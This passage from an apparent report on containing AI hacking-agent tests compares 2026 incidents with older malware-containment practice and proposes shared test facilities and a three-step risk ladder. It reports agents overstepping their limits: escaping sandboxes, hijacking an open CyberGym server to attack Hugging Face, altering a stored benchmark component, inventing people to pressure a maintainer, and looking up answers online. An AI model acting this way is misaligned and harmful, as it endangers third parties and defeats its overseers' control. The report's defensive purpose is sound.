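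The CyberGym paper is less clear about network access. In one example, an agent installed a missing tool partway through a task, so it presumably had some way of fetching software. This probably mattered little in 2025, when the best model solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but it would matter much more if a lab ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same set-up today. People keep using a benchmark long after the models it was built for are obsolete, and they may not think to tighten the sandbox when they change the model.

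Three of the projects describe telling outsiders what they found. The CyberGym and ExploitGym teams promised to report new software flaws privately and keep them secret for no more than 90 days, and Kapoor's group warned Apple. None of the three describes a similar routine for accidents, when victims need to be told within hours. A one-page appendix could hold the seven response steps from the previous section, with names and phone numbers filled in.

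### The CyberGym server that anyone could use

Outside agents caused the worst known spillover from a research project's software. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a CyberGym application on the public internet that had no login and was hosted on Modal, a cloud company. One agent took control of the application's container, and agents then used it to relay requests to other services, collect the results and launch part of the attack on Hugging Face.

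Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* explains that a customer had designed the application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. Modal adds that its own platform was not breached and that no other customer's work was affected. The sandbox therefore protected its host, but the container could reach the internet, so the agent could put a third company at risk without breaking into Modal.

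Nobody has publicly identified the customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites one unnamed source who tied the infrastructure to CyberGym, and Modal declined to comment on the connection. OpenAI's later report confirms that it was a CyberGym application but doesn't name an operator. Other organisations use CyberGym too, so the name on a server doesn't show who set it up. It also isn't known whether the customer had forgotten the application or was still using it.

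A research group could easily make this mistake. A hacking benchmark often needs a server that accepts whatever the agent has written, runs it against a vulnerable program and returns the result. If someone puts that server online without a login, strangers can use it to run their own code for free. A student might do this so that a colleague abroad can use the server for a week. It could then stay online after the paper is finished and the student has graduated, until someone questions the bill.

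A group that leaves a server open may never notice any harm, because the victim is someone else. But when the victim investigates, the trail leads to that server first. Hugging Face, for example, named Modal in its published timeline as the place the attack was launched from. A small group could have to explain an attack by an agent it never ran, and without logs it would have little evidence in its defence.

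Modal recommends that anything on the public internet should require a login, accept connections only from approved addresses, and reach only the outside systems it needs. It also advises treating all code from users as untrusted. A small group should also give every test server a named owner and a timer that shuts it down after, say, two weeks unless the owner renews it. This takes almost no effort and still works when everyone has forgotten about the server.

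Benchmark creators can endanger others just by storing the solutions. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted by Axios, the only customer assets the agents accessed were ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions, in five datasets. Benchmark creators should keep private solutions offline, or at least encrypt them and store the key elsewhere.

Inside OpenAI's network, one of the agents also replaced a stored copy of a component of the CyberGym benchmark with its own version, in an attempt to make its target machine load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the altered copy. Still, a group that takes its benchmark from a shared store should recheck the files before every series of tests.

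### Why few known accidents prove little

In these cases, small groups' agents did far less damage than those of the big companies. They invented a phone number and attempted some spam, while the big companies' incidents included the break-in at Hugging Face. However, these cases don't show that small groups are safer.

An accident becomes public only if someone notices it, works out whose agent was responsible and decides to publish. Suppose that small groups have ten accidents in a year. They notice one in five, and half of the groups that notice publish an account. These figures are invented, but they give each accident a 10% chance of becoming known. If the accidents are independent, the chance that the public hears of none is

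(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If there had been no accidents, there would certainly be no reports, so a year without reports is only about three times as likely with no accidents as with ten. If none of the groups keeps logs and no victim traces the attack, a year without reports is equally likely in both cases and so is not evidence for either. The estimate of one in five may even be too high, since Anthropic took months to find its own incidents.

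This also makes careful groups look worse than careless ones. The invented phone number is publicly known because Kapoor's group kept complete logs, read them and published what they found. A group that had checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have reported a complete success. Universities and funders should be slow to hold a minor, well-documented mishap against a group, since it shows that the group's logging works. They should question a group at least as closely if it has run hacking agents for years and has no mishaps to report.

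Much of the record is also out of date. 3CB tested models from 2024, and CyberGym's first results come from models that failed most of its tasks. A weak agent may stay in a badly built sandbox because it can't find the way out or gives up early, so a group can learn very little from it about what Kimi K3.1 Pro would do in the same sandbox.

ExploitGym comes closest to good evidence. Seven models attempted 898 tasks each, more than 6,000 runs in all, some with very capable agents. The paper reports no escape. However, the model judges reviewed only the runs in which an agent had retrieved the flag. The researchers read some other transcripts by hand but don't describe a systematic search of the failed runs. OpenAI's agents misbehaved mostly on tasks they couldn't solve, so a group that wants to know whether its agents misbehaved has to read the failed runs too.

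Small groups could improve this record by adding a few lines to every paper stating how many runs they made, what the agent could access, how they reviewed the transcripts and how many incidents they found, even if they found none. "We are not aware of any incidents" is very weak evidence of safety. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a group that reported 200 runs, a review of every transcript and a network log with no outside connections.

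## What earlier open security research shows

Universities and volunteer groups have run live malware and watched real intruders for more than twenty years, and the careful ones seem to have done outsiders little harm. They controlled what the compromised machines could send out, and they had someone who could shut an experiment down. Many other researchers published work on live malware without explaining how they contained it. Limits on outbound traffic and a person who answers complaints would help with AI agents too. But malware researchers could usually assume that a virtual machine would contain their samples, which isn't a safe assumption when testing a capable agent.

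### Letting a little traffic out

Malware is hard to study on a disconnected computer because much of it waits for instructions from its operator. With an open connection, it may send spam or attack strangers. Researchers have therefore tried to let out just enough traffic to keep it working.

The Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation, had a similar problem with human attackers. Its members connected vulnerable computers, called honeypots, to the internet and recorded what intruders did after breaking in. LinuxSecurity's *Know The Enemy* explains that an intruder could use a honeypot to attack someone else. A network of honeypots therefore had to limit what could enter and leave, and to record everything the intruder did.

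The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* describes a gateway that all traffic had to pass through. The gateway counted outgoing connections and blocked any beyond a set limit. The volunteers also had tools that slowed outgoing traffic and dropped or altered known attacks. The requirements reprinted in the book *Honeypots* call for at least two layers of control, in case one fails, and at least two ways of raising an alarm. Both the software and a person must be able to step in.

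Each network's own administrator set and enforced the limits. This didn't take a big budget. *Honeynets Applied to the CSIRT Scenario* describes a Brazilian network that started in March 2002 and used free software to keep costs low. It's harder to judge how well the limits worked, since a volunteer who missed an attack on a stranger would not have reported it. Limits on the number of connections work best against floods and mass scanning. They would probably not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package, which takes very few connections.

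A team from Berkeley, San Diego and Microsoft built something much stricter. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a malware "farm" that they ran for six years. They started each new sample with every outside connection blocked and worked through four steps:

1. Run the malware while sending all its traffic to a dummy server, which accepts everything and gives no meaningful reply.
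2. Study the traffic to work out which connections fetch instructions and which are attacks.
3. Allow only the connections that fetch instructions, and define them as narrowly as possible.
4. Run the malware again, and repeat until it works without reaching anyone it could harm.

A separate computer, the containment server, could let each connection's traffic through, slow it, drop it, rewrite it or send it to a decoy. The team recorded all traffic both inside the farm and where the farm connected to the internet. They also checked whether their own addresses had appeared on public blocklists of spammers and attackers.

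Two incidents show why the team was so strict. In 2008 the team was studying Storm, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. The dummy server began receiving attempts by Storm's relay machines to log in to outside websites and plant malicious code on their pages. Articles at the time often stated that the relays did nothing malicious themselves. If the team had believed the articles and given the relays a looser connection, those attacks would have reached real websites.

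In June 2009 they let samples from another botnet send a single test email to a Gmail server. The message contained no spam, but Google recognised the botnet's distinctive greeting sent with it, and the farm's addresses ended up on a blocklist. The team stopped allowing even harmless-looking test messages.

Apart from a few such cases, the farm stayed off the blocklists for six years. This is fairly good evidence that it sent out little spam and few noisy attacks, though a blocklist would probably miss a quiet break-in. One ordinary server was the gateway throughout and handled five or six experiments at a time.

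But the farm took a lot of skilled work. Someone had to write the rules for new kinds of malware by hand, and the team couldn't automatically check that the rules worked as intended. Kreibich and colleagues also report that the researchers behind Botlab, a similar project, stopped analysing new samples because they decided they couldn't rule out harm to others. A small group testing agents needs to be willing to stop for the same reason, which is easier if nobody's degree depends on the result.

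### A shared laboratory for live malware

DETER, a shared set of computers for security experiments, gave researchers remote access to a malware farm, which most of them can't build themselves. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security funded it from 2003, and it opened in March 2004. *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* (Benzel, Braden and colleagues, 2007) describes about 300 machines in Los Angeles and Berkeley. A later presentation by DETER put the number at about 440 and described the approval process as very light, with access for researchers from most of the world.

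DETER's staff enforced the rules. An applicant had to describe what could happen if containment failed and explain, for example, why a simulated worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) couldn't infect computers outside the experiment. The reviewers were conservative and took into account that the applicant might make mistakes.

At first, anyone who wanted to run real malware needed the staff to disconnect the testbed from the internet and help run the experiment. Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, in *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed*, proposed in 2007 to let researchers run some of it from a distance. They sorted malware into classes loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories:

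| Class | Malware | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't change as it spreads, and antivirus software recognises it | On the shared testbed, by remote control |
| 2 | Changes its form, but antivirus software still recognises it | On the shared testbed, by remote control |
| 3 | Changes beyond recognition, or infects the hardware | Case by case, with extra restrictions |
| 4 | Unknown | Only in complete isolation |

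For the first two classes, the staff would load the malware from a disc and keep it locked until a firewall isolated the experiment. The researcher could then see and control the machines only through a remote view of the screen. Afterwards, the system would wipe the machines and check the results with antivirus software before releasing them.

The rules for going online were also strict. DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, a help page for a platform that DETER has since replaced, told users they would never get unlimited outside access. They had to get permission and list the outside addresses their experiment needed. All outside traffic went through an extra machine that logged any forbidden connection, and users had no administrator rights on it. A small group testing an agent needs very similar controls.

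By 2007 the DETER testbed had lost containment only when someone made experimental changes to its control software, such as adding a feature. That is a good record, but most of the experiments used simulated worms that couldn't infect anything. Later experiments used real malware. For example, Deng, Shi and Mirkovic ran recent samples on DETER's machines, some completely cut off and others with limited connections, to find out how much malware depends on the internet.

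DETER hired a team from Sandia, a US government laboratory, to attack its testbed. The team found several exploitable flaws that nobody had triggered by accident, and the staff fixed them at once. A four-person lab can't hire Sandia, but it can ask another group to spend a weekend trying to break out of its sandbox. DETER's history is also a reason to repeat that test whenever someone changes the system.

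Alwabel, Shi and colleagues wanted to open such laboratories to many more people. In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, they argued that automatic containment would let even novices run live malware safely. Their proposal is probably the closest precedent for letting a student society test a hacking agent, and it relies on the testbed's safeguards to make up for a novice's lack of caution.

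### Someone to answer complaints

PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers on which researchers tried out new internet services, had a different problem because its experiments were meant to exchange traffic with strangers. *Experiences Building PlanetLab* (Peterson, Bavier and colleagues, 2006) describes a network of 700 machines at 336 sites in 35 countries. Universities hosted the machines but usually didn't know the people who used them, so a badly designed experiment could look like an attack from a university that had no part in the experiment.

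PlanetLab recorded the source and destination of all outgoing traffic, along with the experiment responsible. Every machine also ran a public website. Anyone who received unwanted traffic could enter its source address in a browser, look up the researcher in charge and complain by email. PlanetLab copied its support staff on every complaint.

This worked reasonably well for a network engineer. Linsalata (2012) told a mailing list for network operators that tracing some odd traffic to PlanetLab took less than a minute, and that the support staff had replied. Linsalata didn't consider the traffic malicious but wanted a way to opt out in advance. Home users found the system more confusing, and some thought PlanetLab had put spyware on their computers.

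A central office at Princeton enforced the rules on PlanetLab. Peterson (2008), in *Understanding and Resolving Conflicts on PlanetLab*, explains that the office traced each complaint, asked the researchers for an explanation and could suspend the experiment until they had fixed it, without switching off the machine for its other users. Under the membership agreement, the researcher and the researcher's home institution were responsible for an experiment's behaviour, not the university that hosted the machine.

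PlanetLab's *Security Notice* lists nine incidents from December 2007 to August 2009. PlanetLab's office disabled experiments in three of them. One had created spam pages on wikis, and the other two had helped distribute copyrighted films. After one of the film cases, the office also shut out the researchers' whole university until the professor in charge appealed. In most of the other incidents, the researchers agreed to leave certain addresses alone or the complaint turned out to be a false alarm. Publishing such a list takes little effort and lets a host or a victim see how the group deals with its mistakes.

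Good records didn't satisfy everyone. One site threatened legal action after receiving three packets, the small units of data sent over the internet. After getting about two requests a second for a few days, an internet provider retaliated by flooding PlanetLab's office with traffic. Brett, Bowman and colleagues report in *Securing the PlanetLab Distributed Testbed* that another organisation's threats of a lawsuit led several hosts to take their machines offline. A group testing AI agents should expect hosts to be at least this nervous, especially after the summer of 2026.

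PlanetLab also handled a serious break-in well. In or before 2004, an attacker used a stolen key to take over many of its machines. Within 10 minutes of learning about it, staff restarted the entire network in a safe mode that preserved the disks for investigators. AISI needed up to an hour to stop far fewer machines, although its staff first had to work out what the agents were doing. PlanetLab could act so fast because it had expected a break-in and built the remote restart beforehand.

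PlanetLab's next precaution after the break-in, making each experiment expire unless the researcher renewed it, was less successful. The system gave no warning before it deleted someone's work, so researchers renewed for as long as they could, and some held a contest for the longest-lived experiment. Only professors could create experiments, and busy ones shared their passwords. A timer on a forgotten test server is still a good idea, but it should send a reminder first.

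PlanetLab's founders had hoped to hand most of the central office's work to others over time, but they concluded that the network couldn't have grown without the office. With about 300 hosts and 300 research groups, an agreement between every host and every group would have meant 90,000 agreements. Instead, each host and group could make one agreement with the central office at Princeton. But anyone who broke into that office could have taken over every machine.

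### What malware papers left out

DETER and PlanetLab had staff to enforce the rules, but many malware researchers worked on their own. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose authors ran malware or used data from such runs. Containment was relevant to 28 of them. The counts below are calculated from the survey's percentages.

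| What the authors wrote about containment | All 28 papers | The 11 from leading conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Described it | 6 (21%) | 3 (27%) |
| Nothing | 20 (71%) | 7 (64%) |
| Stated that they used none, or described too little | 2 (7%) | 1 (9%) |

When Rossow and colleagues were unsure about a paper, they gave it the benefit of the doubt, and they also looked for a description of containment in related technical reports. But they didn't contact the research teams, so some of the 20 that didn't describe their containment may have contained the malware well. Containment still mattered, because malware had internet access in three quarters of all 36 papers.

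The AI projects in the previous section look similar, since only one of the five described limits on its agents' internet access. Five projects are too few for a precise comparison, but both fields seem to have treated containment as a routine technical detail that readers don't need. Rossow and colleagues suspect that deadlines and page limits were partly to blame, and that some researchers didn't see why the details mattered.

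Conference reviewers could have enforced good practice in this research, but nobody did. The leading conferences did barely better than the rest, so a conference's prestige is a poor guide to the safety of the work it publishes. Rossow and colleagues wanted every team to block or redirect spam, infections and flooding attacks, and to describe how. Ideally, the team would also report any containment failures. A conference could ask the same of papers on AI agents with almost no extra work, by refusing to review any that omit this information.

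### Experiments on people who hadn't agreed

Some of the best-known failures had no containment at all, because the researcher released the experiment on the public.

Robert Morris's worm, which led to the conviction described earlier, is the oldest of them. It began spreading on November 2, 1988. Morris apparently wanted it to spread quietly, but misjudged how often it would copy itself onto the same machine. The copies piled up until the machines stopped working. A common estimate is that it hit 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

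Morris could not stop the worm once it was loose. A friend posted an anonymous apology with instructions for blocking it, but the network was so disrupted that few people saw the message in time. System administrators at different universities worked out their own repairs and had no central place to share them. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports and coordinate the response to such emergencies. Many countries later set up similar teams.

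CERT was an improvement, and today it helps volunteers whose agents escape. But a response team can't switch off an agent running on someone's home computer.

In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 poorly protected devices and used them to scan the entire internet. The scanning software was supposed to use little of each device's capacity and disappear when the device restarted, and the researcher left a note with a contact address. The researcher published the results the next year as the "Internet Census 2012", and other scientists found the data useful.

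These precautions were thoughtful, but only the person running the experiment enforced them. The device owners hadn't agreed to take part, and most would never have seen the note. If the software had broken a device that someone relied on, the owner would have had no institution to complain to and no name to give the police. Even a careful anonymous group testing AI agents would leave anyone it harmed in the same position.

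The University of Minnesota case involved a known institution and an ethics board, and it still went wrong. In 2020 two researchers there used false names to send deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, to see whether anyone would notice. They said they had made sure none of the flawed code got into Linux. The university's ethics board had decided the project wasn't research on human subjects, though it depended on deceiving people, some of them volunteers.

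In April 2021, a leading Linux maintainer banned all contributions from the University of Minnesota after another member of the same research group sent changes that looked suspicious. Linux developers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that 39 needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

In a similar case at AISI last July, an agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Minnesota researchers had at least planned their deception and could explain it afterwards. In both cases, an outsider's caution helped prevent harm. The ban also punished many people at Minnesota who had nothing to do with the project, so a university's other programmers have good reason to care how its AI lab runs tests.

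An ethics board may miss this kind of problem because it usually asks whether a study has human subjects, and a hacking test formally has none. The board would do better to ask who could be harmed if the agent escaped, as DETER's reviewers did.

### Researchers who governed themselves

Security researchers have also tried to agree on rules without waiting for a law. The Menlo Report, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computer research. Under the report, researchers should respect people, weigh harms against benefits, share the burdens fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. They should also consider people outside the study whose computers or data it affects.

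The principles fit agent tests well, but the report relies on researchers, ethics boards and reviewers to apply them. The Minnesota project came eight years later, so principles alone evidently don't stop a team that hasn't noticed it is experimenting on people.

Researchers who want to study the Tor network can send their plans to the Tor Research Safety Board before they begin. The board's members, who are volunteers, point out risks and suggest safer methods. Tor's users include dissidents and journalists, so a careless study could put someone in danger. The board's standard advice includes experimenting on a private test network where possible and attacking only one's own traffic.

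The board can't forbid a study, and a reckless researcher can choose not to consult it. It is still a good model for small groups, because many of the mistakes in 2026 were ones an outsider might spot in an hour. A few experienced volunteers could read a student society's network plan and ask how anyone knows that the sandbox is offline. Such a board would most help careful people who lack experience, which probably describes most student societies.

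The Conficker Working Group did the most ambitious volunteer work. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers. Each infected machine checked a new list of web addresses every day for instructions. Researchers worked out how to predict the addresses, and volunteers from security companies, universities and internet organisations registered or blocked them first. When a new version raised the number to 50,000 a day, the group persuaded the managers of more than 100 internet domains, such as those of individual countries, to help.

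A review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security credited the group with mostly keeping the worm's operators from using the machines they had infected, but found that it had failed to get those machines cleaned. Volunteers could organise faster than governments did, but they depended on companies and domain managers to block addresses, and they had no power over the millions of owners who didn't know or care that their computers were infected. Small groups testing agents would have the same trouble after an escape, because they could trace what the agent did and warn people but couldn't make anyone repair the affected systems.

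### How far an agent resembles malware

Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could do anything inside a virtual machine but couldn't get out of it. This was reasonable for most samples in 2011. Malware carries out the attacks its author wrote, and if none of them works, it usually repeats them or stops. Some of the farm's spam programs stopped when a mail server sent an unexpected greeting. A capable agent that meets the same obstacle may try something else, as OpenAI's agents did for weeks.

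The difference isn't absolute. Malware often checks whether it is in a virtual machine and behaves differently if it is, so the GQ team kept some physical computers for samples that wouldn't run in virtual ones. Rossow and colleagues found that more than a third of the active malware families they ran sent out details about the test machine, such as its username or network address. AISI's OpenClaw agent deduced much more from similar clues, but malware researchers already knew that a test machine shouldn't contain anything private.

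The human intruders in the Honeynet Project's traps are a better comparison. An intruder chooses each step, notices odd details and may look for a way around the limits. The volunteers therefore assumed that someone clever would try to attack outsiders from their machines, and they wanted controls that an intruder would find hard to detect. A group testing agents should make the same assumption. It should also expect an agent to work faster than a person, and expect many agents to be active at once if it starts many runs.

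The table sorts the older practices by how well they suit a capable agent.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Block all outbound traffic by default | Yes | It doesn't depend on guessing what the agent will try |
| Allow a connection once it has looked harmless in earlier runs | Only with great care | An agent may use the same connection differently next time |
| Log traffic on a machine that the experiment can't control | Yes | The record survives even if the agent takes over the sandbox |
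| Name a person who answers complaints and can stop the experiment | Yes | A victim needs this whatever sent the traffic |
| Let antivirus software clear the results for release | No | An agent can write attack code that no scanner has seen |
| Rely on a virtual machine alone | No | An agent may look for flaws in it |

The GQ team's step-by-step method needs the most adjustment for agents. It worked because a sample usually did much the same thing in each run, although one sample sometimes behaved like a member of one botnet and sometimes like a member of another. Agents vary far more. An agent that has used a software site properly in ten runs may still use the site to leave a message in the eleventh. The four-person lab's trial runs correspond to the method's first two steps, but the lab never goes on to open a connection.

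DETER's classes also need a different test for agents. DETER classified malware by whether antivirus software recognised it, but an agent has no fixed form to recognise. By DETER's logic, a hacking agent belongs in class 4 with the unknown samples, which ran only in complete isolation. A group could reasonably relax that isolation for a weak, unmodified model that other people have tested thoroughly.

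Groups testing agents could use PlanetLab's complaint system almost unchanged, but it works only if the people affected notice something. PlanetLab's experiments tended to annoy people because they contacted so many machines. An agent that quietly breaks into one company may produce no complaint, as happened with two of Anthropic's victims. A public contact can therefore supplement a group's own monitoring but is a poor substitute for it.

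AI agents are easier to test without internet access than malware was, because the capture-the-flag tasks used to test them usually work offline. Cutting off the internet often ruined a malware experiment because the sample could no longer receive commands.

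## Shared test facilities and staged access

In late 2026, no public facility appears to offer small groups everything they need to test a hacking agent on the open internet. The closest is SPHERE, an American testbed for computer security research, which can isolate an experiment completely but is still under construction. Other public programmes supply computing power, software or access to a model, but users have to arrange containment themselves.

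### What the host would do

Suppose the four-person lab wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro against a simulated company network of 20 machines. On its own, the lab would first have to build that network. A shared facility would keep several such networks ready. The lab would send its harness and a description of the test, and the staff would choose a network, load the model and check every outside connection before starting the agent.

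The network limits would be enforced on equipment that the lab can't change, so a student couldn't open a connection to fix an installation problem. Transcripts and traffic records would go to storage that the lab can read but not edit. This would also protect the lab, which could later show that it hadn't deleted anything.

The host and the lab would also agree in writing on who can stop a run and what evidence would justify stopping it. The person on duty at the facility should be able to stop a run without asking the lab, because the lab will usually have a reason to want it to continue.

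Smaller hosts could give outsiders somebody to call by copying a rule from CloudLab, another American research testbed. CloudLab's staff are usually the first contact for complaints about a misbehaving experiment, and they sometimes put the person complaining in touch with the researcher responsible.

Getting this right would take a host a lot of skilled work. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Several of its teams worked on these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. No volunteer collective could do this much work, but a host could do it once for all its users.

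A rough budget gives an idea of the price. Assume that the facility rents 24 graphics cards, enough for Kimi K3, at $3 an hour each, and pays five people $150,000 a year each to cover every hour of the week. The annual cost is

24 × $3 × 8,760 + 5 × $150,000 ≈ $1.38 million

The lab's 200 attempts need about 60 hours on those cards, so the facility could host at most 146 such projects a year. If it is always full, each project would cost about $9,500, compared with $4,320 for the rented cards alone, so supervision roughly doubles the price. If it is half empty, each project would cost about $19,000. The budget also leaves out pay for the people who build the ranges and read applications, so the actual cost would be higher.

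Capacity also depends on staff hours. If staff worked 40 hours a week and stopped every run when they went home, the same cards could serve only about 35 projects a year.

### SPHERE

The University of Southern California, Northeastern University and the University of Utah are building SPHERE with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). SPHERE grew out of DETER, the older malware testbed. According to SPHERE's *Latest News*, the project began its fourth and final year of funding in October 2026 and is preparing to move from construction to regular operation.

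SPHERE already accepts outside users, including researchers, teachers, students and companies, who register and wait for approval. Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2026) counted about 150 research users and 1,000 educational ones in March. They offer SPHERE for "security-critical, adversarial, and privacy-sensitive AI experiments" that are hard to run on ordinary shared supercomputers, and they allow controlled work with malware. A sealed hacking test seems to fit that description well. SPHERE also hosts capture-the-flag exercises for students and automatically records how each experiment was set up and run (Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues, 2026).

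SPHERE has three security policies. The standard policy allows ordinary web connections and remote logins. The expanded policy gives wider internet access, with automated monitoring, for work such as measuring the whole internet. The containment policy cuts the experiment off completely. A group testing a hacking agent should ask for containment, because the standard policy would let the agent look up answers on GitHub, as Kimi K3 did at Frontier Security.

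SPHERE has only ten servers with graphics cards, and Kimi K3 would fill three of them even if each had eight large cards. *SPHERE* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) describes user support by chat, which falls short of having someone on duty overnight with the authority to end a run. For now, SPHERE looks like a good place for a sealed test of a smaller model.

### Computing power without containment

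The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is far bigger and has a different purpose, which is to give American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models supplied by government, universities and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. On September 1, 2026, the NSF announced a NAIRR operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and says that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

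The new centre will coordinate the suppliers, run a national portal, and train and support users. Its published list of duties doesn't include containing dangerous experiments or responding to incidents. NAIRR has supported some security research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that tested whether AI coding assistants could be manipulated into inserting hidden malicious code. But a group that wants to run a hacking agent would have to ask the computer's supplier for permission and provide its own sandbox.

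The same goes for Britain's public AI supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which are general research machines that also run other people's work.

SPHERE and NAIRR might eventually complement each other. Mirkovic's team is exploring ways to connect them, including pilot projects. A small group could test Kimi K3 without owning any hardware if the model ran on a NAIRR computer and the agent's commands ran inside SPHERE. The link between the two would need monitoring and should carry only the model's text.

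The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that lets researchers inspect and alter a large open model's internal calculations without hosting a copy. The NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for it, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, and it runs on a supercomputer in Illinois. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models of up to 405 billion parameters, about a seventh of Kimi K3's size. NDIF could help a group find out why an agent cheated, but it isn't a place to run the agent freely.

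### Free tools and supervised queries

AISI doesn't rent out its laboratory, but it shares much of what it has learned from running one. In June it released an Engineering Playbook for users ranging from individual researchers to new institutes. The Playbook covers building tests, isolating them, auditing calls to models, running the research platform and hosting the largest open-weight models. AISI says organisations can use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". That is optimistic for a student society, but the Playbook could save months of work for a university that wanted to become a host.

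AISI has kept adding tools, including Transect, which it introduced this autumn to help people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Another tool, optstop, ends a series of tests once the estimate is precise enough. This saves money on computing and slightly improves safety, because the group does fewer runs that could go wrong.

EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have demonstrated a different form of access. PulseAugur's *EleutherAI and OpenMined enable third-party LLM data safety evaluations* describes how it works. An outside evaluator writes a query and tries it on made-up data. The data's owner then reviews the query, runs it on the private data and returns the result, so the evaluator never handles the data directly.

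This was a demonstration with training data, and nobody seems to have built a similar service for agents, though the same procedure could work. A small group would develop its test on its own computers with a weak model and a dummy network, then submit the test harness. The facility's staff would read it, run it with the strong model and send back the scores and transcripts, after removing any working attacks. The group couldn't explore interactively during a run, but it would never have to contain the strong model itself.

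| Resource | Status and funding | Who can use it | Capacity | Hacking or autonomy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHERE | Trial users only; NSF, last of four funded years | Approved researchers, teachers, students, companies | About 150 research users in March; ten servers with graphics cards | Malware and adversarial AI work allowed; sealed hacking tests seem to fit |
| NAIRR | Becoming permanent; $35 million for the operations centre | US researchers and teachers | About 900 teams since 2024 | Some AI security research; users need their own containment |
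| NDIF | Running; $9 million from the NSF | Researchers and students | Lists models of up to 405 billion parameters | Built for studying models' internals |
| UK public AI computers | Running; government money | Mainly UK researchers | Supercomputers | General research machines; ask first |
| AISI's tools and Playbook | Free; Playbook since June 2026 | Anyone | The user's own hardware | Yes, at the user's own risk |
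| EleutherAI and OpenMined | Demonstration | Evaluators whose queries pass review | Small | No, training data only |

Funding may be available for more shared test facilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* invites proposals for environments where researchers can study large groups of agents over long periods "without risk of uncontrolled deployment". These environments are only proposals for now, and a testbed full of interacting agents would need particularly good containment, given what OpenAI's agents did once they could exchange messages.

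### Grading tests by danger

Biology laboratories use four safety levels, from an open bench for harmless microbes to a sealed suite for the deadliest viruses. DETER applied the idea to malware. No comparable scale for AI agent tests seems to be in general use, but parts of one exist.

SPHERE's policies come closest to a working version, but they assume that the riskiest experiments can run in complete isolation. That suits a sealed hacking test but not the riskiest agent tests, which need the internet. For example, a self-copying test on live servers would be as dangerous as the experiments in SPHERE's strictest category, yet it would need a connection that only the looser categories allow.

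AISI chooses precautions separately for each evaluation, which is more flexible but depends on experienced judgement that a volunteer group may not have.

In RUSI's report on outside access, Hurel and colleagues also use a scale, which they took from earlier work. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. At the highest, the evaluator can also see its weights and training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, whether they plan to test spelling or hacking, so for these models the grade has to depend on the test.

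Grading agents is also harder than grading microbes, because biologists usually know which microbe they will be handling before they choose a laboratory, while agent tests are often run to find out how dangerous the agent is. The safe course is to grade a new model by the worst result that seems plausible, and to relax the grade once evidence supports doing so. The group should grade the test again whenever it retrains the model or gives the agent better tools.

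### Standards published since August

Several bodies have published standards for evaluators since the summer's incidents, mostly about how to design a test or whose results to trust.

The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft framework in August and took comments until October 6. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to develop tests for their own purposes. The method could help a small group decide what to measure.

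AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. They also say the company must not own the evaluators or make their pay depend on the findings. They want companies to admit several organisations with different views. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows practices that expand on AEF-1, a separate Forum standard.

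Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own proposals for outside assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report would reveal a flaw that criminals could use, but a delay with no deadline would let the company decide when the public hears bad news.

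A shared facility could adopt the Forum's conditions almost unchanged, with the host taking the company's role. For containment, it would do better to start from AISI's protocol and SPHERE's policies.

### A three-step ladder

The ladder below is a synthesis of DETER's classes, SPHERE's policies, AISI's practice and the failures of 2026. No standards body has adopted it.

| Step | Tests | Where they run | Main conditions |
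|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public hacking tasks, offline | The group's own sealed sandbox | A second person checks the connections; the group reviews every transcript |
| 2 | Developing new exploits; copying a model between isolated machines | Separate offline hardware, or a testbed's containment policy | An outsider reviews the plan; encrypted storage for working attacks; a plan for reporting flaws |
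| 3 | Tests on the live internet; self-copying to outside servers | A supervised facility only | Staff watch throughout, can block actions and can stop the run; the host has a response plan and insurance |

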